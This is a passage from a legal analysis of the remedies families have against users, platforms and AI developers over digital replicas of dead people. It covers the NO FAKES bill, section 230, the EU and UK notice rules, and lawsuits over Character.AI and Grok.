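A developer is liable for a product only if it is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified individuals, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that use. An app that sells the voice of one dead singer would qualify, as would the small add-on files that hobbyists share to make a general image generator reliably reproduce one actress. The minimum liability is $5,000 per product for an individual, $25,000 for most companies, and $750,000 for an online service that has made no good-faith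 effort.

The bill expressly exempts suppliers of general-purpose tools from direct and secondary liability for the replicas that users publish. OpenAI could therefore receive a hundred complaints about videos of the same dead comedian and not be liable for continuing to supply the model that made them. As the operator of the Sora app, however, it would have to remove the clips that the right holder identified, assuming that videos users generate and post there count as user uploads. The exemption is one of the bill's most important choices, and whether it is justified depends on what developers can reasonably prevent.

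### Getting a clip taken down

Most families would use the notice procedure without going to court. The notice must identify the dead person and the clip, explain where to find the clip, and state a good-faith belief that it is an unauthorised replica and that no exclusion applies. Anyone who signs on the right holder's behalf must swear that they are authorised to do so.

A platform that hosts users' uploads must also remove matching copies, but only those uploaded after it has processed the notice. It finds them with a digital fingerprint, a code computed from a file that identifies duplicates of it. If forty accounts reposted the clip before the foundation complained, the foundation has to point to all forty. A new clip made from the same prompt has a different fingerprint and needs a new notice. The bill has no equivalent of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour deadline, and it imposes no general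 duty to look for replicas.

The family can also find out who posted the clip. If they submit a copy of the notice and a sworn statement of purpose, the clerk of any federal district court must issue a subpoena ordering the platform to disclose what it knows about the user's identity. A judge doesn't have to consider the request first. For a widower facing an anonymous account, identifying the poster may matter more than the $5,000.

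However, anyone who sends a notice without considering in good faith whether the clip is parody, biography or news is treated as having knowingly misrepresented the facts, and owes at least $25,000 per notice. A son who sends one careless notice about an obvious parody could owe more than the user who posted three unlawful clips of his father.

### News, biography and satire

The bill excludes news, biography, criticism, satire, fleeting uses, and advertisements for such works, much as California's AB 1836 does. One difference is that a biographical film loses its protection if it falsely appears to be an authentic recording, even if its maker did not mean to deceive anyone. None of the exclusions applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct, so the colleague could not defend his picture as satire if it met the federal definition of such conduct.

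The outcome for the park-bench video of Williams would depend, as in California, on whether an invented chat is biographical. For the clip of King robbing a grocery store, a judge would have to decide whether the joke commented on anything, because the exclusion for satire covers only *bona fide* satire that is consistent with the public interest. Many of the clips that hurt families most are jokes that may not qualify.

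Defendants cannot escape liability by labelling the replica as AI-generated or unauthorised, which makes the bill much better for relatives than French law on this point. A label would still help a film-maker show that a biographical film is not presented as real footage.

### Which state laws would survive

The bill would override state claims that protect a person's voice and likeness against digital replicas in expressive works, such as films, songs and online videos, except for claims that existed on 2 January 2025. California's AB 1836 took effect a day earlier, so claims under it would survive. Williams's right holder could still claim the California law's $10,000 minimum, twice what the bill would require of an individual. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would also survive, including its liability for those who supply tools for making replicas.

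The position in New York is less clear. Its 2021 replica rule existed on the cut-off date, but the broader version of December 2025 did not. A defendant would argue that only the older rule survives, along with its disclaimer defence. Losing the broader version would be less serious because the federal claim allows no disclaimer defence.

States could still pass laws on sexually explicit replicas and on replicas in elections. They could also extend heirs' rights over merchandise, which is not an expressive work. They could no longer write stronger rules for replicas in videos, so it might be too late for a state to give relatives, rather than whoever owns the right, a claim over such clips. Claims for emotional distress would probably survive, because they predate the cut-off and protect the relative's peace of mind.

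### The free-speech objection

On 30 September 2026 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut a single senator can block. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting, Cruz objected and asked whether AI videos like those President Trump shares, or satire from sites like *The Onion*, could break the law. Cruz objected again on 17 November.

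He had voted for the bill in committee, although *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026), by the consultancy Cogent Strategies, reports that he, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns there. It also reports that Alex Padilla raised concerns about the burden on platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, criticized the 2025 version more strongly. It argued that the takedown system would lead platforms to filter lawful speech, and that the subpoena would unmask anonymous speakers on an accuser's word.

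Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and is aimed at scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Supporters can also point to a coalition that spans Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms (S&P Global, 2026). None of these points answers Cruz's question, but the bill's exclusion for satire does on paper, and *The Onion* would very probably win in court.

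The bill gives platforms a reason to remove satire before a court has ruled on it. Suppose a user posts a realistic clip in which Ronald Reagan, who died in 2004, scolds today's Republicans, and the rights holder sends a takedown notice. If the platform leaves the clip up and a judge later decides that it was not satire, the platform owes at least $25,000. If it removes the clip, it owes nothing, because the bill gives the user no claim against it. To ask for the clip back, the user has to sign a statement before a notary, swear to it under penalty of perjury and accept being sued in federal court. Even then, the platform may decline to restore it.

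The bill does protect platforms that make honest mistakes. A platform that has registered an agent owes only actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. But the clip of Reagan clearly is one, and the protection does not cover a reasonable belief that a replica is satire. Extending it to cover that belief would be a small change and would address much of Cruz's complaint. It would also weaken families' position by giving platforms more room to refuse them.

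The courts would probably have to settle the rest. The sponsors' best precedent is a 1977 decision in which the Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act. He was alive and lived off ticket sales, so his case is an imperfect guide to a right that can last seventy years after death. That right is hardest to justify for famous people who died long ago, because others have good reasons to depict historical figures. It is much easier to justify for the woman in the road accident, because nobody needs to imitate her to discuss anything. Yet her husband would probably lose the right after ten years, while a performer's estate could hold it for seventy.

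## Claims against users and platforms

Unless Congress passes the NO FAKES bill, American families have to rely on existing claims against the person who posted the content or the company that hosted it. The person who posted it is usually more to blame but harder to find. The platform has money and can delete the content in minutes, but American law protects it from most claims over what its users post.

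### The case for making the user pay

The argument for holding the user liable is that they chose the dead person as the subject, knew what the content was for, and published it. They therefore caused the harm and could easily have avoided it by choosing another subject or keeping the result private. The Chinese guidance on AI disputes follows similar reasoning. Zhao explains that users who deliberately write prompts to produce infringing content may be liable for it.

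All three premises hold for the colleague who made the sexual picture, but they fit the other cases less well. Whoever set up Jennifer Crecente's chatbot chose her as its subject and published the profile, but did not write the chatbot's replies. A fan who posts a clip of Robin Williams on a park bench may think of it as a tribute. The bookkeeper's neighbour only asked a question, so making users pay would not help the widow.

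Even a blameworthy user may not be worth suing. James Bulger was two when two older boys abducted and murdered him in Merseyside in 1993. The BBC's *James Bulger's mum seeks AI law to curb clips of murder victims* describes videos in which an animated child tells the story of his murder in the first person. Some of the accounts that posted them made similar videos about victims from around the world, apparently to earn money from views. A British government source told the BBC that the posters could face prosecution under the Communications Act, but the police would first have to find them, and they could be anywhere.

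An individual user may have no savings to pay damages. Household insurance generally excludes harm that the policyholder intended, so an insurer is less likely to pay if the user meant to hurt the relatives. By the time the family wins, other people may have posted thousands of copies.

### Finding out who posted it

An American family that does not know who posted a clip can sue "John Doe", a placeholder name, and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the platform's records of the user. Filing the lawsuit in federal court costs $405. The platform normally warns the user, who has a few weeks to object, and then hands over its records. These often contain only an email address and the IP addresses (numbers identifying internet connections) from which the user logged in. The family needs another subpoena to make the internet provider match an IP address to a customer.

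If nobody objects, a subpoena to identify an anonymous user typically takes a few months and costs several thousand dollars in legal fees. A contested subpoena can take more than a year and cost tens of thousands. Internet providers often delete their connection records within a year, so a family that spends the first months grieving may start too late. A user who connected through a VPN may never be identified.

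American judges protect anonymous speech, so many require evidence before they allow a subpoena to identify a poster. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a Delaware town councillor wanted the name of someone who had insulted him online. The state's Supreme Court held that he needed enough evidence to take a defamation claim to trial, which he lacked. But it did not require claimants to prove the poster's state of mind at this stage, because they can hardly do so without knowing who the poster is. Relatives such as Drew Crecente would need the same exception, since they cannot prove what a stranger intended.

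Copyright owners can already get a subpoena from a court clerk for a small fee, without filing a lawsuit. The NO FAKES bill would create the same kind of subpoena for replicas. If the husband in the sexual-image case took the photograph on the memorial page himself, he could probably use a copyright subpoena to get the platform's records.

In England, courts can order a platform to identify a wrongdoer, but the applicant normally has to pay the platform's costs as well as their own. Families outside the United States can also ask an American court to order disclosure of the name for use in a lawsuit at home, and Japanese claimants regularly do.

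### What section 230 blocks

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The victim of a libellous letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if a social network carries the letter, the victim can sue only the writer.

Complaining to a platform does not make it liable for what a user posted. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He received many abusive calls and death threats and complained to the company, but similar advertisements kept appearing. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 1997, reasoning that if complaints created liability, companies would delete whatever anyone complained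 about. Under that ruling, which other courts have widely followed, a widower who repeatedly complains to a platform about a sexual picture of his wife has no better distress claim against it than if he had never complained.

Winning against the user may not get the content removed either. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a defamation case against a former client who had not defended it, and the trial judge ordered the review site Yelp to delete the client's reviews. The Supreme Court of California held that section 230 protected Yelp from the order. The same court had ruled in 2006 that section 230 also protects individuals who repost what others wrote. People who share a degrading clip they did not make are therefore probably protected from a relative's distress claim.

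Courts disagree about whether section 230 protects platforms when they recommend content. According to Eric Goldman's blog (2026), a federal judge in California held in March 2026 that section 230 protected Meta when its algorithms spread scam advertisements but, in a companion case, not when its AI tools had helped write them. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had taken a different view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), treating TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a ten-year-old girl, who died imitating it, as TikTok's own speech. That view is of limited use to bereaved families, who would still have to prove that the company meant to distress them.

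In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, dismissed pretrial appeals by Meta and TikTok in a large group of cases about the harm social media does to its users. It did so because section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", according to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). The ruling let thousands of lawsuits go forward, as Axios reported in *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). If a trial judge rejects a platform's section 230 defence, the platform may now have to go through a whole trial before it can appeal, so it has more reason to settle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, in a post republished by TagTeam, warned that services would remove lawful speech in response to spurious threats.

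### Perfect 10 and Hepp

Section 230 has no effect on "any law pertaining to intellectual property". This exception covers federal copyright law, but federal appeals courts disagree on whether it also covers state publicity rights.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007, reproduced on Justia), an adult magazine whose models had assigned it their publicity rights sued two companies that provided payment and hosting services to websites using its pictures. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property. It reasoned that state laws vary a great deal and a website is visible in every state, so a company would otherwise have to comply with all of them.

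Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television newscaster, found that a photograph taken of her in a convenience store without her knowledge had been used in a Facebook advertisement for a dating service. In the Third Circuit's *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), two of the three judges held that section 230 did not block her claim under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. They noted that the section's intellectual property exception covers "any law", while other parts of the same subsection specify federal or state law. They also relied on legal dictionaries that list publicity rights as intellectual property, and on the similarity between a celebrity's endorsement and a trademark. Judge Cowen dissented, largely for the Ninth Circuit's reasons.

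*Hepp* helps heirs but not other relatives. The judges quoted the Supreme Court's statement that the right of publicity has "little to do with protecting feelings or reputation". A relative's distress claim is entirely about feelings, so a court is very unlikely to treat it as intellectual property.

Suppose a platform carries an advertisement in which a dead Pennsylvania newscaster recommends a diet pill, and a sexual picture of a woman who was not famous and died the same week. The newscaster's daughter and the woman's husband each ask the platform to remove the content, and it ignores them both. The daughter can sue the platform in Pennsylvania because that state's publicity right lasts thirty years after death. Section 230 blocks the husband's distress claim, even though he has suffered more.

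| Claim | Against the user | Against the host, Third Circuit | Against the host, Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited publicity right | Yes | Possible under *Hepp* | Blocked |
| Relative's distress or privacy | Yes, if the facts support it | Blocked for hosting; unsettled for recommendations | Blocked |
| Copyright in a source photograph | Yes | Possible if the host ignores a notice | Possible if the host ignores a notice |

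The daughter's advantage has limits. In *Hepp*, the Third Circuit stressed that Pennsylvania's statute protects only people who have invested time, effort and money in their likeness, and it gave no opinion on other states' laws. Right of Publicity Roadmap notes that the decision also does not settle claims by people whose likeness has no established market value. A federal court in New York later held that section 230 blocked a likeness claim, a ruling that JD Supra contrasts with *Hepp*. That claim relied on New York's older statute, which protects living people's privacy. The state's newer law on dead personalities classifies the right as property, so heirs there may have a stronger claim against a host than living people do.

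Where the family sues also matters. The Third Circuit dismissed Hepp's claims against Reddit and the image site Imgur because their business in Pennsylvania had no connection with her picture. A family in that position may have to sue where the company is based, which for many platforms is California, in the Ninth Circuit. It could also sue in Delaware, where many companies are incorporated and federal courts follow *Hepp*.

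### How much a letter can achieve

Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued Meta in Delaware over 2024 Facebook advertisements that falsely showed him endorsing cannabis-derived products, which he had opposed all his life. Arkansas law makes an online service liable only if it knew of the misuse of a person's likeness or of facts that made it apparent. In *Huckabee v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Phipps (2026) wrote for a panel that revived the claim. The panel thought it plausible that the misuse was apparent to Meta, given the combination of Huckabee's suspicious supposed change of heart, similar fakes that Facebook had carried before, and a link in one advertisement to a counterfeit Fox News page. The opinion does not bind later courts, and it leaves open whether Meta itself used Huckabee's likeness commercially.

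An advertisement in which a dead man recommends a new product is an even clearer warning sign to the platform, at least if he was famous. If he was not, his family has to alert the platform. *Courts Are Echoing The Third Circuit’s Repeal of Section 230*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog about an earlier ruling in the case, observes that under a knowledge-based publicity statute Huckabee could have stopped the advertisements with a letter, a remedy section 230 would not have allowed.

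Goldman, a law professor, strongly criticizes the 2026 ruling. He argues in *Scammy Ad Lawsuits Keep Vexing the Courts* that claimants can always find some fact from which a court might infer that a platform knew, and asks how Facebook was supposed to check the page behind every link. This is a good objection to inferring knowledge from general circumstances, but it is much weaker when a daughter has sent the platform a letter with the exact address of the clip and a copy of the will.

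### Europe: anyone may complain

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) gives hosts a safe harbour, but they lose it if they know about illegal content and do not act promptly. Under article 16, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 16 DSA*, every host must let "any individual or entity" report content they consider illegal. The sender does not have to be an heir or relative, so an unmarried companion, who has no say under Germany's picture rule, can report content on the same terms as a widow.

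The notice has to explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. The host must then decide without undue delay and tell the sender the result. If it removes the content, it must tell the user why. Whoever loses can appeal to the platform free of charge for at least six months. They can then go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decision is not binding. Small companies are exempt from the appeal rules, but they still have to accept notices.

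Relatives can therefore use the procedure easily, but it creates no rights for the dead. Content is illegal only if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so a family in Germany relies on the picture rule and a family in France on its own injury. A notice establishes the host's knowledge only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The sexual picture meets that test in Germany because the woman died a month ago and her husband is complaining. The Williams clip does not meet it, because a moderator would have to work out when he died, whose consent the law requires and whether the joke counts as parody. In any case, the German ten-year period has expired.

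EU law gives living victims more protection. In 2018 an anonymous user of a Romanian marketplace posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it about an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it, according to Greenberg Traurig. *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces* (Wahl, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held Russmedia responsible for the personal data in the advertisement. According to LexBlog, one of the court's reasons was that the site did little to restrict anonymous advertisers, which left victims unable to identify them.

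The ruling rests on the GDPR, which does not protect the dead. If the woman in the road accident had survived, she could have argued that the ruling also applies to the service that hosted the local group. Her husband cannot make that argument on her behalf, though he might have a claim of his own if the post named him.

### Britain: complaints about crimes

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to let users and "affected persons" report illegal content. An affected person can be the subject of the content or the parent of a child who is its subject. James Bulger's mother, Denise Fergus, seems to qualify, although a platform could argue that her son no longer counts as a child because he would now be in his thirties. The widow or parents of a dead adult are not on the list, but they can open an account and complain as users. The Act's section on dead children concerns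 what they did online while they were alive.

A greater difficulty is that content is illegal under the Act only if it amounts to a criminal offence, and most replicas of the dead are not criminal in Britain. The bookkeeper's widow therefore has no illegal content to report. A husband could argue that the sexual picture is an illegal intimate image, although it is unclear whether the law on such images protects a dead woman. The government told the BBC that videos like those of James Bulger count as illegal "where an offence is committed", which leaves the platform to decide whether one has been.

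The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies heavily but cannot order them to remove a particular video, and families receive no part of a fine. Ofcom examines whether a company's systems are adequate. For instance, its investigation of X, opened in January 2026, covers whether the company properly assessed the risk of people in Britain encountering illegal content (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

In 2024, after users of Character.AI made chatbots of two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, Ofcom confirmed that the Act covers services on which people share chatbots they have made. The Act would therefore cover the Crecente profile. But it did not clearly cover a standalone chatbot that answers one person at a time, like the one the bookkeeper's neighbour used. On 16 February 2026 the government promised to bring such chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin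 (2026).

### Is notice and takedown enough?

Supporters of notice and takedown reasonably argue that a platform cannot tell which of millions of clips a family has approved, but the family can. Complaints cost little, need no lawyer and can get content removed within hours. Character.AI removed the Crecente profile on the day of the complaint, faster than any court would have acted.

The harm is often done before a platform responds to a complaint. In the Russmedia case, even removal within an hour was too late. If the dead woman's neighbours see the sexual picture on the first evening, deleting it the next day will not make her parents forget it. A rule that makes a platform liable only for ignoring a complaint gives them no remedy for the time it was online.

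The family also has to find the material. In the *Perfect 10* case, the Ninth Circuit rejected a magazine's notice that required the recipient to search through 22,185 pages of pictures, and held that copyright law puts the burden of policing infringement "squarely on the owners". A magazine can hire staff for this, but a mother has to watch the videos of her murdered son or ask someone close to her to do it. Fergus told the BBC that when you see such an image, "it stays with you". The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly criticises OpenAI's opt-out system for Sora videos because it leaves grieving families to take the first step.

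The Bulger videos also kept coming back. In July 2023 the chairwoman of his memorial trust told Sky News, in a report republished by Newsio (2023), that there had been more than 100 clips on TikTok and that some were still getting through. TikTok said it had removed them, according to LBC's *James Bulger’s mother condemns ‘disgusting’ AI clips on TikTok of murdered son* (2023). About two years later the BBC found similar videos on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. The platforms removed the videos that the BBC had pointed out, but Fergus said TikTok had not responded to her requests. TikTok said it finds 96 per cent of rule-breaking AI content before anyone reports it, but that figure cannot include videos that nobody has noticed.

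The usual objection to making platforms search for replicas themselves, which I find persuasive for most content, is that they would have to check everything that everyone posts, using software that can recognise a face but can't tell why it is being shown. A filter for James Bulger's face would also catch news reports and documentaries about his murder, which his mother does not want. The chairwoman of the trust told Sky News that his mother, Fergus, doesn't mind people talking about James, because it raises awareness. A filter for Christopher Pelkey's face would have blocked the video that his family made. EFF adds that where liability depends on state law, platforms have a reason to apply the most restrictive state's rules to everyone. The DSA expressly rules out a general duty to monitor.

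European courts have held that platforms can be required to remove more than the post complained about, without a general duty to monitor content. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a national court may order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one the court has already found unlawful, as long as Facebook does not have to assess the legality of each one afresh. In March 2025 a Frankfurt appeal court went further in a case about deepfake advertisements that misused the face of Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German doctor and television presenter. It held that once he had reported one video, Meta had to find and remove near-identical ones without waiting for another complaint.

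That rule would spare families much of the searching, and it would limit the risk to lawful speech because a person has already examined the original. It would work well for the colleague's picture, which the group's members might crop or repost. It would be less effective against the Bulger videos, because anyone with a generator can make a new one with a different face and script.

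## Claims against model developers

Deleting a clip does not stop the software that made it from making more, so relatives who keep finding new clips have a reason to sue the developer. Developers are easy to identify, many can pay damages, and in the United States section 230 may not protect them. But a developer usually does not know of the dead person, and the relatives still need a claim that the law recognises.

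A claim against a developer depends heavily on what the company supplies. Sora 2 is a general-purpose model, and most of the videos people make with it have nothing to do with the dead. An app that offers the voice of one dead singer is different, because its developer chose whom to imitate and the app has little other use. Some developers also run the feed where the results appear, and Elon Musk's company xAI went furthest with Grok. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), users of X could tag Grok in a post, ask it to edit an image and get the result posted publicly in reply, so the company's software both made the picture and published it.

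### Who creates the output?

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, so it doesn't protect a company that is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a model helps to create a clip, its developer seems to lose the protection.

The ruling that goes furthest is *Bouck v. Meta*, a March 2026 decision on scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks that Meta's AI tools had helped to write. The judge accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The judge gave the example of a scammer who asks for an advertisement promising high weekly returns and receives slogans that he never thought of.

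Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026) point out that the judge could have said only that Meta contributed to the advertisements. A contributor is liable like an accomplice, and the claimant has to prove its knowledge or intent, whereas a creator can be directly liable for some wrongs without either. This difference matters to relatives because the developer usually knew nothing about the person who died.

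The opposing argument is that a model processes what users type as neutrally as a feed sorts their posts (Fortune, 2025, reported both sides). The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises the scholar Arias, who reasons that all of a model's content comes from third parties, so its developer cannot be the speaker. A Chinese copyright ruling lends this some support. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a user owned the copyright in a portrait made with Stable Diffusion because the user had chosen the prompts and settings and refined the result. By the same reasoning, it would be odd to treat the developer as the author of an offensive image.

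Neither view fits every output. The colleague who made the picture asked for the sexual content that makes it harmful, even if the software drew the body. The bookkeeper's neighbour asked an innocent question, and the false embezzlement conviction came entirely from the model. Section 230 therefore protects a developer least in the fourth test case, where the widow also has the most trouble finding a claim at all.

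American courts have not settled whether section 230 covers AI-generated output. An opinion piece in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, noted that no court had explicitly extended it that far, and Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) still called the question an issue of first impression. AI companies have not pressed the argument very hard. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner observes that section 230 has not played a central role in the individual injury suits against them, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance generative AI from it when a senator asked him in 2023.

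The *Bouck* reasoning could greatly help heirs in California. If a clip of Robin Williams is partly OpenAI's own content, the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10* ruling would not block a claim, and his right holder could try to sue OpenAI under AB 1836 for producing the replica. OpenAI would reply that the user produced it, and the statute does not make clear which of them did.

Plaintiffs who get past section 230 can still lose. The *Bouck* investors got past it, but in June 2026 the same judge dismissed their suit because, if Meta had made the false statements, the claim was really one of securities fraud, which federal law did not let them bring in that form. Relatives could face a similar problem. A widow who proves that the developer itself made a false statement about her dead husband would be suing for defamation of the dead, which most states do not allow.

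### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability avoids some of these difficulties. It makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes, often without proof of carelessness. American courts developed it for things like cars and ladders and have generally refused to apply it to the ideas in a book.

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. The online guide AI Standard of Care notes that the company did not invoke section 230.

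On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expression in the conversations. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The claims against Google also survived, partly because Google had allegedly supplied a component. The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

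Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeal court reviewed the order, so other judges may follow or ignore it.

Users also made chatbots of Garcia's son, Sewell. In March 2025 her lawyers found several on Character.AI that showed his picture and tried to imitate his personality, including one with a call feature that used his voice. The company removed them. Her lawsuit was about his death, though, and the settlement doesn't show what a claim over the imitations alone would have been worth.

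Drew Crecente could use Judge Conway's distinction to argue that the service was defectively designed because it let anyone build a character from a private person's full name and photograph without any check. This claim would not depend on anything the chatbot wrote in his daughter Jennifer's name. But American product liability law normally requires physical injury or property damage, and his anguish at finding the profile is neither. Sewell Setzer's mother did not face this difficulty because her son died.

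Negligence may be more promising, though no court seems to have tested such a claim by relatives against a developer. Claims like the Catsouras family's tend to fail against strangers, because strangers owe the relatives no duty of care. But in *Bouck*, the judge held that the investors did not have to show a special relationship, since Meta had allegedly done more than stand by while others committed fraud. A company whose model generates the image also does more than stand by. Juries have also begun to find fault with software design. Zhao mentions a California jury that in March 2026 found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user.

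### The Grok lawsuits

The largest body of litigation about an image model began after many X users prompted Grok to undress people in photographs around New Year 2026. Image generation had opened to all X users in December 2025, and xAI restricted it on 8 January. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Elon Musk, told Fortune (2026) that users had altered pictures from her profile. She sued in January, alleging that Grok is a defective product.

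Four people are suing xAI in a proposed class action in San José. Three of them posted ordinary photographs of themselves on X and found altered versions within days. According to Quinn Emanuel, an American law firm, the complaint filed in January includes a defamation claim, on the theory that the pictures falsely suggested someone had photographed the claimants that way. A dead woman's family could not use that theory, because no one can sue for defamation of the dead.

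The fourth claimant's facts are closer to the sexual-image case. She says that her father used Grok to make sexual images from childhood pictures of her. Nobody shared those images on X, so her claim depends on xAI having supplied the generator, not on its role as a platform. If she succeeds, a widower could cite her case against the company that made the tool his wife's colleague used, even though the picture appeared in a group that the company did not run.

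Much of the litigation so far has been about where to sue. X's terms send users' claims to a federal court in northern Texas, and xAI argues that the three X users accepted them by clicking a "Got it" button. The judge in San José declined to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A New York judge had already refused, in July 2026, to delay the transfer of a woman's similar case to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)). Relatives who never opened an account may be better placed than the people depicted, but a widower who found his wife's picture while logged in to the service could face the same argument about its terms.

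xAI has meanwhile sued a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that the company accuses a South Carolina man of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, while it defends lawsuits that blame the company for what Grok makes. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because a court can hold both the person who asked and the company that supplied the picture responsible. A developer that has to pay a family may also want to recover the money from the user.

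Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's sexual deepfakes on 23 November 2026, the first states to do so. They allege that Grok's developer, now part of SpaceX, misled the public about Grok's safety and promoted a "spicy mode" that turned photographs of real people into sexual images. Oregon's attorney general said the company had "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). A claim that a company deceived consumers does not depend on whether the person in a particular picture was alive. But any penalty would normally go to the states that bring the claim, not to that person's relatives.

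### Statutes aimed at tools

Some legislatures have made supplying the tool unlawful in itself. Liability under most of these statutes depends on the tool's main purpose, which distinguishes an app that sells one dead singer's voice from a general-purpose model.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act takes this approach to voices and likenesses. The family of any dead Tennessean could use it against a service built to produce unauthorised replicas. A claim against an ordinary voice-cloning app would be harder, because the app copies whatever recording a customer uploads, sometimes with permission. The company would argue that the app's purpose is cloning and that customers are responsible when a clone is unauthorised. Presley's rights holders face a similar defence from Suno, whose software makes songs of every kind, so their better argument may be that Suno itself made his voice available to the public.

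California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, extends an existing civil claim over sexual deepfakes to anyone who knowingly facilitates them or recklessly helps to make them. It is aimed at services whose primary purpose is creating such material. If a hosting or payment company receives evidence that it is keeping such a service running and continues for 30 days, the court presumes that it acted knowingly. Public prosecutors can also sue. But the private claim belongs to the "depicted individual", and the statute does not provide for one who has died, so the husband in the sexual-image case would face the same argument as under New York's law on sexual depictions.

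A Minnesota law signed in May 2026, after votes of 132 to 1 and 65 to 0, bars websites and apps from letting users create realistic fake nudes of real, identifiable people, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps*. The law has no purpose test, so a general-purpose model that does this is as exposed to liability as a dedicated "nudify" app. The penalty can reach $500,000 per violation. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, calling it an overbroad ban on free speech.

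A federal judge refused to block the law just before it took effect, and refused again on 4 September. He wrote that the constitutional issues "are complex", and gave weight to xAI's delay in suing and the harm the state wants to prevent (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)). He also wrote that xAI does not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images (quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026)). He has not yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

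The law would fit the widower's case well if a dead woman counts as a real, identifiable person. She clearly was one when the colleague copied her photograph. The NO FAKES bill, by contrast, would shield suppliers of general-purpose tools.

### Europe's new product rules

A new EU directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. Sora 2 and the current version of Grok came out before that date, so the old rules still govern them unless a later change is substantial enough to make a new product.

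The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company also cannot reduce what it owes because a third party, such as the colleague, contributed to the damage. These are large advantages for relatives, who can rarely discover what safeguards a company considered and rejected.

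The directive's definition of damage makes these claims difficult. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, and personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Grief alone is not enough, nor is an invasion of privacy or an insult to someone's memory. A mother who sees a sexual picture of her dead daughter and develops post-traumatic stress disorder could qualify. Prolonged grief disorder is also a recognised diagnosis, but the company would argue that the death caused it, and a court would find it hard to separate the effect of the picture from that of the loss.

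The directive also distinguishes software from information. Under its preamble, the content of digital files is not a product, in line with a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer would argue that a false sentence about a bookkeeper is the same sort of information. His widow could reply that the defect is in the software that keeps inventing convictions. That seems right, but it would help her only if she had become ill.

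### China: a voice and a duty to act

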